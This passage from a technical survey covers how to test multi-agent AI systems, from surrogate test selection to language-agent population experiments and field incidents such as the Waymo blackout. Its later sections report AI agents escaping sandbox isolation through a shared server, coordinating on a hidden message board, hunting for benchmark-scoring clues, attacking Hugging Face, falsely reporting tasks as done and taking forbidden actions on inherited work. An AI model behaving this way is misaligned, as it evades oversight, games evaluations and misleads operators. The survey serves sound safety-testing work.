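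Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, updated the surrogate during testing. They first trained it on results from a different version of the agents. In one set of experiments, they drew 20% of the tests at random from the operating distribution. For each of the other 80%, they kept drawing starting conditions until the surrogate predicted a failure probability above 0.5. After every 5,000 tests, they retrained the surrogate on the new results.

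A surrogate's average precision is 1 if it ranks every failure above every pass, and roughly the failure rate if it ranks tests at random. Over 150,000 tests, average precision rose from 0.12 to 0.59 for three agents that navigate to landmarks, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for three predators chasing a prey. The predator surrogate was still a poor predictor. At two minutes per run, 150,000 tests would take about 208 days on one simulator.

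When fewer tests can be run, Yang and colleagues combine three surrogates and mainly adjust the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests, the combination scored 0.54 on navigation and 0.15 on the chase, compared with 0.21 and 0.10 for the single surrogate. But they had trained one of the three on results from the system they were testing, and that surrogate alone scored 0.67 and 0.15. The experiment therefore shows that the method can identify a good surrogate when one is available, but not how well it would work on a new system without one.

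These surrogates take the positions of all agents over the first five frames as input, so the simulator must run briefly before each prediction. With three agents, the input has 60 numbers. The input grows with the number of agents, so a surrogate of this design would have to be rebuilt for a group of a different size.

### Finding the agents whose failure does most harm

A tester may also want to know which agents would do the most harm if an adversary controlled them. Li and colleagues look for the most harmful set of $k$ agents out of $n$. A large group has too many such sets to try them all, but that alone doesn't make the problem hard. If each agent did a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others, the tester could rank the agents by harm and take the top $k$.

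Finding the worst agents is difficult because the harm they cause can overlap. If two robots would block the same corridor, controlling both does little more damage than controlling one. Sets can overlap in the same way in the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to pick $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Li and colleagues show that any maximum coverage problem can be rewritten as a choice of agents, so a fast way to find the worst agents would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

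There is a second problem inside the first. To measure the harm that a subset can do, the tester has to train an adversarial policy for it, which is too expensive to repeat for many subsets. Li and colleagues avoid this with a mean-field approximation, which replaces the other agents, taken one by one, by their average behaviour. They estimate each agent's value $V_i$ under attack with the update

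$$V_i \leftarrow \mathcal{B}V_i - (\varepsilon_i + \xi + \varepsilon_i \xi)\,\lVert Q_i \rVert .$$

Here $\mathcal{B}V_i$ is the usual estimate, the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the next state. $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 if the adversary fully controls agent $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\xi$ is the share of agents it controls, and $\lVert Q_i \rVert$ measures the size of the agent's ordinary Q-values. If the adversary controls 10% of the group, the factor in brackets is 1.2 for an agent it controls and 0.1 for every other agent. The network that estimates $V_i$ learns from recorded runs in which all agents cooperate, so the tester doesn't need to train an adversary for each subset.

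The program then selects agents one at a time. The greedy version adds the agent that lowers the average estimated value the most. To select 100 agents out of 1,000, it considers 1,000 candidates for the first place, 999 for the second and so on, about 95,000 in total. Another version uses reinforcement learning to take later choices into account.

As the formula is written, an agent's estimate depends on how many other agents the adversary controls but not on which ones. For a fixed $k$, the estimated harm is therefore a sum with one term per agent, without the overlap that made the problem hard. Li and colleagues prove that their decomposition preserves the best solution, but the proof applies to their mean-field model. In a real group, two particular agents may do far more harm together than the model predicts.

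### Results for groups of 50 to 400 agents

The experiments covered a simulated battle, a taxi service and a flock that follows the fixed rules of the Vicsek model. The table shows some of the 18 settings, with scores after the adversary had learned to use the chosen agents. Lower scores mean more harm in the battle and taxi tasks, and higher scores mean more harm in the flock.

| Task | Agents | Controlled | Random choice | Best earlier method | Best new version |
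|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 64 | 8 | 298 | 295 | 282 |
| Battle | 144 | 18 | 731 | 650 | 505 |
| Taxi | 100 | 16 | 172 | 141 | 154 |
| Taxi | 100 | 36 | 884 | 794 | 652 |
| Vicsek | 400 | 140 | −480 | −410 | −303 |

At least one of the two new versions did the most harm in 17 of the 18 settings. The exception was the taxi task with 16 agents out of 100, where a method from *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did the most harm. That method evolves sets of critical agents and was designed for small groups. With only 8 of 64 agents under control, careful selection made little difference, and the results for random choice varied by more than the gap between the methods.

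In the larger battle, the number of controlled agents mattered more than the choice of agents. Controlling the most harmful 18 lowered the score from 731 to 505, but controlling 36 chosen at random lowered it to 250.

Li and colleagues also compared their estimates with attacks they had trained. The correlation was 0.97 in the battle and 0.91 in the taxi task, so the mean-field estimate was a good guide in these two environments. The most vulnerable agents were near the enemy in the battle and near the centre of the map, where most customers were, in the taxi task. In both cases, an agent's vulnerability depended on where it started, so a tester can't expect the same agents to be critical in every run.

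The result estimates how bad a failure could be, but the true worst case may be worse because both the selection and the attack are approximate. It does not estimate how often such a failure would occur. If 18 of the 144 agents broke down at random, the chance that they would be exactly the worst subset is less than one in $10^{22}$. But an attacker could choose that subset deliberately, and a local hazard could disable neighbouring agents together.

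When a test fails, the first agent to behave strangely may not be the one that caused the failure. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trace failures to their source by measuring how strongly each agent's actions affect the others' value estimates. They report 88% to 99% accuracy in tests that included groups of three and five agents, assuming that each failure starts with a single agent.

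### What happens in the tests that a filter skips

Like the 0.222 at the junction, the share of selected tests that fail is not a failure probability. In Speaker Listener, that share reached 22.7%, although only 5% of ordinary runs counted as failures.

It is more dangerous to assume that the skipped tests would have passed. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 unfiltered tests of Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, and 291 failed. Only 65 of those had a gap at the start, so DisQ would have skipped 78% of the failures. About 500 starting states had a gap, and 13% of them led to failure. The failure rate among the other 4,500 was 5.0%, hardly lower than the overall rate of 5.8%. In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ would have skipped 89% of the failures with a shared network and 94% with separate ones.

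When selected tests all pass, the result also covers only the kinds of states that were selected. Suppose a filter flags 10% of starting states and 3,000 flagged tests all pass. By the rule of three, flagged states fail with a probability below about 0.001, so they add at most 0.0001 to the overall failure probability, but the tests place no limit on how much the other 90% add.

To estimate the overall probability, the tester has to combine the two groups. If $a$ is the share of starting states that the filter flags, then

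$$P_{\text{fail}} = a\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{flagged}) + (1-a)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{skipped}).$$

Estimating the last term requires running some tests that the filter would have skipped. In the Simple Spread example, even the best division of runs between the two groups would need only about 3% fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, because most failures are in the skipped group. If the true failure probability were 0.001 and a better filter flagged 10% of tests containing 99% of all failures, the tester would need about a sixth as many runs as plain sampling. But the tester would have to run skipped tests to know that the filter was this good.

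Because Yang and colleagues include random tests, the results can be corrected for the oversampling of states that their surrogate flags. Suppose the surrogate flags 10% of ordinary starting states and 20% of tests are random. Flagged states are then 8.2 times as common in the tests as in operation, and other states are only a fifth as common. Importance sampling therefore counts a failure in a flagged state as 0.12 and a failure in any other state as 5. Yang and colleagues use such weights to correct the surrogate's training, but a tester could also use them to estimate the failure probability. The random tests are also useful on their own. If a campaign of 150,000 tests included about 30,000 random ones and all of those passed, a tester could rule out a failure probability of one in 10,000 or more at 95% confidence.

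Failure-rate estimates from genetic search are much harder to correct. The chance that the search tries a particular starting state depends on the results of all its earlier tests, so the tester usually can't calculate the weights. A tester who uses genetic search to find failures needs a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur.

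## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Language-model agents affect each other through what they write, and a run quickly gets expensive when every agent reads what all the others have written. Testers would therefore like to predict a larger population's behaviour from runs with one agent or a dozen. In experiments from 2026, such predictions worked fairly well for a population's average behaviour in one simple task, but less well for the rarer events that a safety test looks for.

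### Twelve agents and a security alert

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, gave populations of 12 agents a security alert, which each agent could escalate to a human or dismiss as harmless. Every agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. In each round, 12 randomly chosen pairs met, so an agent made two decisions per round on average. Each agent chose before seeing its partner's choice, then stored the outcome in a memory that held five entries. Agents could influence each other only through these memories. According to the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lost 50 for differing.

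Each run began with 15 rounds in which all the agents were honest. The researchers then replaced one to six of them with adversaries that always dismissed the alert. They used the model's probabilities for the two answers to measure how likely the honest agents were to dismiss it.

Even without adversaries, a population could behave differently from a single agent. Two of the alerts described the same backup transfer, but in the first a minor log record was missing, and in the second the record had arrived late and matched the rest. A single agent dismissed the first alert with probability 0.39 and the second with probability 0.34. In honest populations of 12 agents, the averages were about 0.26 and 0.54.

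Part of this contrast comes from measuring single agents and populations differently. For single agents, Magistrali and Shani averaged over both answer orders and used a different temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. With the population settings, the single-agent figures would be about 0.36 and 0.25. The gap between the alerts would then be 0.11 instead of 0.04, but interaction still reverses it and more than doubles its size. When an alert's evidence was clear, populations settled close to the answer a single agent preferred.

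### Forecasting an attack from honest behaviour

Magistrali and Shani wanted to forecast the effect of adversaries without running an attack. They first tested a single agent with invented memories, but this overestimated the honest population's dismissal rate for the second backup alert by 0.18. They then used records from 12 runs of honest populations to calculate $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of the five choices in its memory were dismissals.

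Suppose that honest agents dismiss with average probability $m$, and that $k$ of the $N$ agents are adversaries. An honest agent can meet any of the other $N-1$ agents, so the chance that a memory entry records a dismissal is

$$\phi = \frac{k + (N-k-1)\,m}{N-1}.$$

If the five entries are independent, the honest agents' next average is

$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\, \phi^{d} (1-\phi)^{5-d}\, g(d).$$

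The forecast is the fixed point $m^*$, where $F(m^*) = m^*$. At this level, the agents' choices produce memories that keep their later choices at the same level. The calculation relies on a mean-field approximation, as does Li and colleagues' search for vulnerable agents.

For the alert with the missing record, the curve was:

| Dismissals in memory, $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
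| $g(d)$ | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.266 | 0.347 | 0.490 | 0.661 |

Without adversaries, the fixed point is about 0.245. If six of the 12 agents become adversaries, 66% of memory entries are dismissals at first, and averaging $g$ over the possible memories gives 0.41. The honest agents now dismiss more often, which raises the average to 0.46, then 0.47, until it settles at about 0.48. The adversaries directly cause about 0.17 of the total rise of 0.23, and the honest agents' influence on each other causes the other 0.07 or so.

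The slope of $F$ determines whether an attack can have a lasting effect. Here the slope is at most five times the largest step between neighbouring values of $g$, or $5 \times 0.171 \approx 0.86$. Because this is below 1, the difference between any two starting levels shrinks, so the population can settle at only one level and returns to its old level once the adversaries leave. If the slope were above 1, there could be two stable levels, and a temporary attack could move the population permanently from one to the other.

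For the second backup alert, the bound on the slope was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.02, so the data don't quite rule out a second stable level. In the experiments, however, the averages returned close to where they had started after honest agents replaced the adversaries. Eight populations that had faced six adversaries for 5 rounds and eight others that had faced six for 30 rounds returned to averages of 0.529 and 0.531.

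### How accurate the forecasts were

Magistrali and Shani fixed three forecasts for the second backup alert before running the attacks. The forecasts used a slightly simpler version of $\phi$ that lets an agent meet itself. Each outcome is an average over four runs.

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

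All three errors are below 0.01. The tolerance of 0.05 that the researchers had set was easy to meet, since guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed. Interpolation from real attacks with one, three and six adversaries is a better comparison, and its average error was at least 0.016, compared with 0.006 for the forecasts. The researchers derived the curve only from honest rounds, but they had already used the results of those attacks to help choose the model.

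The forecast's accuracy also depended partly on two errors that cancelled out. For a given memory, agents dismissed more often under attack than $g$ implied, but their memories contained fewer dismissals than the binomial formula assumed. When the researchers repeated the test with four adversaries on different hardware and software, eight runs averaged 0.633. The forecast, which now used the exact version of $\phi$, was 0.663.

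For the alert in the worked example, the forecast was much too low. Near the end of a 30-round attack with six adversaries, honest agents dismissed it with probability 0.596, compared with a forecast of 0.478. One likely reason is that there was too little data. At the forecast level, about two thirds of memories would contain four or five dismissals, but such memories were rare because honest agents seldom dismissed this alert. The estimate of $g(4)$ used 97 decisions, and the estimate of $g(5)$ used 11. The method therefore works best when honest agents are already close to evenly divided.

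The adversaries' arguments may be another reason, because the curve is based on the number of dismissals and cannot represent how persuasive they are. The curve implies a rise of about 0.09 with three adversaries. In a separate experiment on this alert, the rise was 0.07 when three adversaries gave no reasons and 0.21 when each added a fixed justification in the style of a senior expert.

A fixed tolerance is even less useful when errors are rare. For one alert, a rule forbade dismissal while an audit record was missing. The probability of breaking the rule was below 0.002 for a single agent and 0.011 for agents in honest populations. With six adversaries who gave reasons, the forecast probability was about 0.010 and the actual probability was 0.049. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost five but still passed the test.

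### From 12 agents to 24 and 48

The researchers then used the curve from 12 agents to forecast larger populations. Each cell gives the forecast and then the outcome.

| Share of adversaries | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 / 0.528 | 0.537 / 0.527 | 0.537 / 0.530 |
| One third | 0.663 / 0.633 | 0.658 / 0.633 | 0.656 / 0.626 |
| Half | 0.717 / 0.688 | 0.710 / 0.681 | 0.707 / 0.674 |

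Every forecast is within 0.05 of the outcome, but all are too high. Magistrali and Shani also calculated narrower ranges that should contain the average outcome 95% of the time. In 8 of 12 conditions, including one with three adversaries and two repeats, the outcome fell below the range.

The outcomes hardly change with population size. A tester who attacked 12 agents and assumed the same result for 48 would have been wrong by at most 0.014. The fitted curve was wrong by up to 0.033, but obtaining it doesn't require running an attack.

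Much of this stability comes from the experiment's design. Each agent remembers five encounters whether the population has 12 members or 48, and $\phi$ depends almost entirely on the share of adversaries. If all the agents wrote in one shared conversation, each would have more to read as the group grew, and the same curve might not apply. Also, unlike a proof with a cutoff, agreement at three sizes doesn't guarantee agreement at a fourth.

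A safety test usually has to measure how often a population crosses some limit, which an average doesn't show. Magistrali and Shani count a population as captured if at least 75% of the honest agents' latest choices are dismissals at the end of three rounds in a row. As the population size $N$ grew, the variance of the round averages fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/N$. Without adversaries, one of eight populations of 12 agents was captured at some point, and three of eight were captured in a repeat. None of the six populations of 24 or the four populations of 48 was captured.

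These samples are too small to give useful capture rates. Four runs without a capture exclude only capture probabilities above 53% at 95% confidence. For 48 agents, one third of them adversaries, the forecast allowed from zero to four captures in four runs, and two occurred. The experiment supports extrapolating the average to larger populations but gives little information about the failure probability.

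### One model, told to conform

All of these populations used the same small model, and the prompt told the agents to match their partners. The results show how strongly that instruction can spread a choice through a population, but not whether agents would conform without it. The agents were also interchangeable and had no tools or plans of their own, and any two could meet.

The researchers tried to extend the work to other model families. Two versions of Qwen2.5, along with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, gave almost every alert a dismissal probability near 0 or 1. Their answers varied too little to estimate a useful curve, so the researchers made no population forecasts for these models. The models could still be swayed by other agents, because a model that gives a near-certain answer on its own can change it after reading a persuasive message.

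In the main forecasts, honest agents couldn't read each other's reasons. When they could read them, their average dismissal probability stayed between 0.41 and 0.52 as the number of adversaries rose from one to six, which was lower than the curve predicted. Agents in practical systems often exchange reasons, so the count-based forecast may fail for the systems on which testers would most want to use it.

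### Who speaks first

Many language-model systems give agents different roles and a fixed order. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents running the same model assess synthetic credit applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the earlier agents' opinions, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orders.

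The paper reports that reordering the agents changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points for small models and by more than 21 for large ones. The ranges it gives for individual models are narrower. The rate varied from 67% to above 95% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and by 14 points for one with 70 billion. The wider ranges may come from other models in each group. In both sets of figures, the effect is smaller for large models, which contradicts the paper's claim that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

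Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. In chains of large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. If the outcome also depends on who speaks first, the more likely explanation for high agreement is that later agents copy earlier ones. High agreement alone doesn't prove this, since four copies of one model might agree anyway.

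If the first speaker largely decides the outcome, a tester could run just one order for each role in first place. That would mean four orders instead of 24 for four roles, and ten instead of 3.6 million for ten roles. The tester would still need to run a random sample of the remaining orders to check that the later positions have little effect.

Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents decide independently and another agent combine their votes. This design guarantees that the order has no effect, but with the 3-billion-parameter model the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it approved 75% of applications from people with low scores and 90% from people with high ones. A test of one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the agents and their instructions stay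 the same.

### Sharing a limited resource

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave three or four agents access to a shared resource, such as power or bandwidth. In every round, each agent saw the total demand in recent rounds and decided whether to request one unit. An overload occurred if the agents requested more units than were available.

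The baseline is a group that chooses at random, with average demand equal to capacity. For four agents and two units, each agent requests a unit with probability 1/2. An overload occurs when three or four agents request a unit, which has probability $4/16 + 1/16 = 31.25\%$. Groups of smaller language models caused an overload in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning respond to the same history in the same way and so make their requests together. But correlation can't fully explain the result for the larger models. If the agents requested a unit half the time on average, mean demand would be two units, and demand could reach three or more in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated the requests were. The larger models exceeded that limit, so they must have made requests more than half the time. Even with no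 correlation, agents that made requests 64% of the time would cause an overload in 53.8% of rounds, and agents that made requests 74% of the time would cause one in 72.5%.

The scoring encouraged frequent requests. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was no overload, or if it stayed out and there was one. Otherwise it lost a point. If the other three agents each request a unit half the time, an agent has a 50% chance of gaining a point by requesting one too and a 12.5% chance by staying out. When all four agents choose at random with the same probability of requesting, none can gain by changing its own behaviour if that probability is about 65%. The overload rate is then 57%, so the smaller models behaved much as one would expect from the scoring. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best policy for earning points can differ from the safest one.

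The comparison between smaller and larger models has other weaknesses. The 43 runs varied the group size, capacity, personality prompts and method of adding randomness as well as the model, and the overload rates are reported without confidence intervals. Personality prompts had a large effect. When three agents based on larger models shared one unit, the overload rate was 25% if the prompt made them all cautious and 89% if it made them all optimistic, compared with a random baseline of 25.9%.

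The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, agents would on average contribute to one in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models belonged to a cluster whose average was 20.6%.

Although correlation may not explain these particular results, it becomes more important as groups grow. If each agent makes a request with probability $p$ and every pair of agents has correlation $\rho$, the variance of total demand is

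$$N p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

A test with four agents could easily miss a correlation that would cause frequent large overloads among a hundred. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance of demand by 1.3 for four agents and by 10.9 for a hundred. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent correlated choices, it raises the overload rate for four agents and two units from 31% to about 35%. A tester would need around 800 independent rounds for that difference to reach two standard errors. With 100 agents and 50 units, the same correlation raises the chance that demand exceeds capacity by more than ten units from about 2% to about 25%.

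### Epidemic models of misbehaviour

Misbehaviour might also spread from one agent to another, like an infection. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose a model in which one agent begins to misbehave by accident. Other agents find its unsafe plan in a message or a shared file and continue it. Each misbehaving agent eventually corrects itself, or an operator isolates or resets it.

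In the simplest version, a misbehaving agent passes its plan to $d$ others before it recovers, and each of them adopts it with probability $q$. It therefore causes an average of

$$R_0 = d\,q$$

new cases. If $R_0$ is below 1, one accident affects $1/(1-R_0)$ agents on average, including the first. If it is above 1, the misbehaviour may spread through much of the population. With $q = 0.5$, for example, contact with one other agent leads to two cases on average and contact with 1.8 leads to ten, while contact with three gives $R_0 = 1.5$. A test with 12 agents could hardly distinguish the last two situations, because either outbreak might reach most of the group.

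Wu and colleagues measured something close to $q$. In 20 scenarios, an agent inherited unfinished work in which the next step was a forbidden action. Across four model configurations, agents took forbidden actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of the inherited ones. Inheriting the work also led to harm more often than a direct request for the same action, by 5 to 45 percentage points. A single-agent test could reveal this weakness if it included realistic messages from other agents, but would otherwise miss it.

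These experiments don't measure how often agents would pass a plan on or how quickly they would recover. Wu and colleagues say that estimating those rates requires experiments with monitored groups of agents, so their model of spread has not been tested at any population size.

Related experiments suggest that simple epidemic models may not fit. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted two such models to the spread of alarm among agents in a simulated evacuation. Neither matched the whole course of events with a single pair of transmission and recovery rates. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports roughly steady spread through simulated populations of 30 agents, whereas spread typically accelerates early in an epidemic. Neither result shows how the spread depends on the number of agents. The closest evidence comes from the alert experiment with 12, 24 and 48 agents, but its adversaries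 never recovered and its honest agents never became adversaries.

### Testing in stages

Since small tests are an uncertain guide to large populations, published guidance recommends adding agents and realism gradually. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats tests of single agents as a foundation but warns that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. It recommends starting with few agents and a limited set of actions in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), then adding complexity as confidence in the safeguards grows. It also recommends deliberately introducing faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or contradictory results from two tools, and measuring whether the group recovers or makes the problem worse.

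The evidence supports using the single-agent stage to find faults, but not to approve a group for use. In the alert experiment, single-agent answers predicted group behaviour well when the evidence was clear but poorly when it was ambiguous. Results like those of Wu and colleagues suggest that this stage should include misleading messages and half-finished unsafe work as well as ordinary tasks.

Some evidence also supports moving from a small sandboxed group to a larger one. Going from 12 to 48 agents changed the average very little when the agents were identical and each remembered a fixed number of encounters. The credit experiment gives a reason to vary the order and the voting arrangement at this stage too, because a larger group in the same arrangement could have the same blind spot. If agents draw on a shared resource, the tester should measure the correlation between their choices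 directly, which is a much stronger test than counting overloads in a small group.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between simplified simulations and real deployment. They ask whether an agent could be judged more like an apprentice, with evidence that builds up over time, but leave the question open. One way to collect such evidence is a limited release, in which a new version first serves a small share of users. None of the experiments described here tested whether a limited release predicts what happens after a full one.

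A release to a small share of agents could miss failures that occur when copies of the new version meet. If 1% of agents run the new version and pairs meet at random, both agents run it in only one meeting out of 10,000, so the release would mostly test the new version among older ones. It could also miss contagion. If only the new version adopts an unsafe plan, and $R_0$ would be 3 after a full release, it is 0.03 when 1% of agents run that version, and almost every outbreak would stop at the first agent. Giving the new version to all the agents in one organisation would be a better test, because its copies would meet each other about as often as after a full release, and any harm would be easier to contain.

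## What has been observed when many agents run in live environments

After a full release, all the copies of a system can interact, and they put a full load on the resources they share. In the two best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, agents failed together through a shared resource, which was a pool of human operators for driverless taxis in San Francisco and a software server for language-model agents at OpenAI.

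### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

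The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of them ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), an account by the county transportation authority, adds that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

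A simple model shows why the size of the fleet mattered. Suppose $n$ cars share $c$ operators, each request takes an operator $s$ minutes, and a car drives for $D$ minutes between requests. Ignoring random variation, each request stops a car for

$$W = \max\left(s,\ \frac{ns}{c} - D\right)$$

minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were available, each request took one minute and cars drove for five minutes between requests, the operators could serve 420 cars without a backlog. With 840 cars, each stop would last seven minutes instead of one. The one-minute and five-minute figures are invented, but any values give a threshold of this kind.

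A test with one car would have passed because an operator would have answered at once. But the test could have measured how often a car requests help at dark signals, and multiplying that rate by the number of cars would have given warning of the overload. A simulation with many cars would also miss the problem if it left out the operators. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages, as one would expect when there are too few requests to overload the operators.

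The robotaxis also blocked each other, as shown in images cited by Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and operators treat each car separately. Smith considers the road conditions unusual but foreseeable, and had already called for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants. Reid and colleagues describe the same danger for language-model agents, whose human overseers can be overwhelmed before anyone can intervene.

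A second mass stall followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Independent faults would almost never stop 100 cars at once, so a common cause is very likely. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether a single-car test would have revealed it. If the cars had lost contact with a central service, for example, a tester could have disconnected one car and seen whether it stopped in its lane.

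### Runs that were supposed to be independent

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox and was not supposed to have any contact with the others. But they all got software packages through one shared server, and some of them found a way to leave messages there.

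The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark scored their work.

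If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% used the board, but those agents strongly influenced each other. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Much of the coordination came from a few agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator, which suggests a true share between 15% and 50%.

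When runs influence each other this much, statistics that assume independent runs are no longer valid. If every pair among 1,200 runs has a correlation of 0.1, the runs estimate a failure rate only about as precisely as ten independent runs would. The runs also no longer measured what one agent could do alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

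Tests of single agents could have revealed part of the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Giving one agent an impossible task would show whether it starts to probe its sandbox. To show how the agent responds to messages from other agents, the test would have to include such messages, as with the inherited tasks that Wu and colleagues studied.

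Earlier signs had also appeared in runs with many agents. In May, an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found notes like it. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents then made the server unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the server, removed a shared credential from new runs and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

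OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance at the time of the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. The validation mistake was to keep relying on isolation after seeing it fail. The repairs closed known routes between the runs, but the runs still shared a server, and nobody had shown that they were now independent.

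### Two weeks in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a smaller study designed to find failures. The researchers gave language-model agents persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, both as ordinary users and as attackers. The paper presents 11 case studies.

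One reported failure, the spread of unsafe practices from agent to agent, requires at least two agents. The others include obedience to people other than the agent's owner, disclosure of sensitive information, destructive commands, runaway resource use and partial takeover of a system. These can all occur when an agent deals only with people, so testers could look for them using one agent and a realistic set of tools. Other agents can still make these failures more likely. For example, two agents that keep answering each other can use up resources that neither would use alone.

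The case studies show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose them as representative examples and were often trying to provoke failures. The paper also describes some unsuccessful attempts, which help show where the agents resisted, but calculating a failure rate would require a count of all attempts of each kind.

In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An operator who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed these failures, so monitoring has to check the system's state directly.

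### How soon a large fleet meets a rare event

Live operation exposes a system to real conditions, including ones that no tester thought to model. It also provides far more exposure than testing can. If an event happens independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, and $n$ cars each drive $d$ kilometres a day, the chance of seeing it within $t$ days is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda n d t}.$$

Take an event that happens once in 10 million kilometres, and cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day.

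| Cars | Average wait for the first event | Time until a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8 years | 20.5 years |
| 300 | 167 days | 499 days |
| 3,000 | 17 days | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 1.7 days | 5 days |

A company that tests 20 cars for a year has only a 14% chance of encountering this event before release. With 3,000 cars on the road, the company will probably encounter it within three weeks.

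The same calculation applies to language-model agents. If one run in 10,000 starts a certain kind of trouble, 500 test runs have a 5% chance of including such a run, and 20,000 runs have an 86% chance. When agents can find each other's messages, one such run may be enough to involve hundreds of others.

As with any shared cause, putting more cars in a city doesn't give a company more chances to observe a city-wide event. If a large power cut hits a city once every five years, a company operating only there waits five years on average, whether it has 20 cars or 2,000. Operating in ten cities would shorten the average wait to six months if their power cuts are independent.

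Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles, about 160 million kilometres, when its cars stalled in San Francisco. By the rule of three, a type of failure that never occurs over that distance has a rate below about one per 54 million kilometres. But the cars drove most of that distance in cities with working traffic lights, so the bound would be little help in estimating the failure rate during a large blackout.

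### What field data lack

A company that counts failures carefully may still not know how many chances there were to fail. San Francisco's 1,593 long stops equal 23% of the 7,000 dark signals crossed, but that isn't the chance of a long stop at a dark signal. A car might stop twice before crossing one intersection, or stop behind another robotaxi between intersections. The two totals may also cover different hours, and the count of long stops leaves out any shorter than two minutes.

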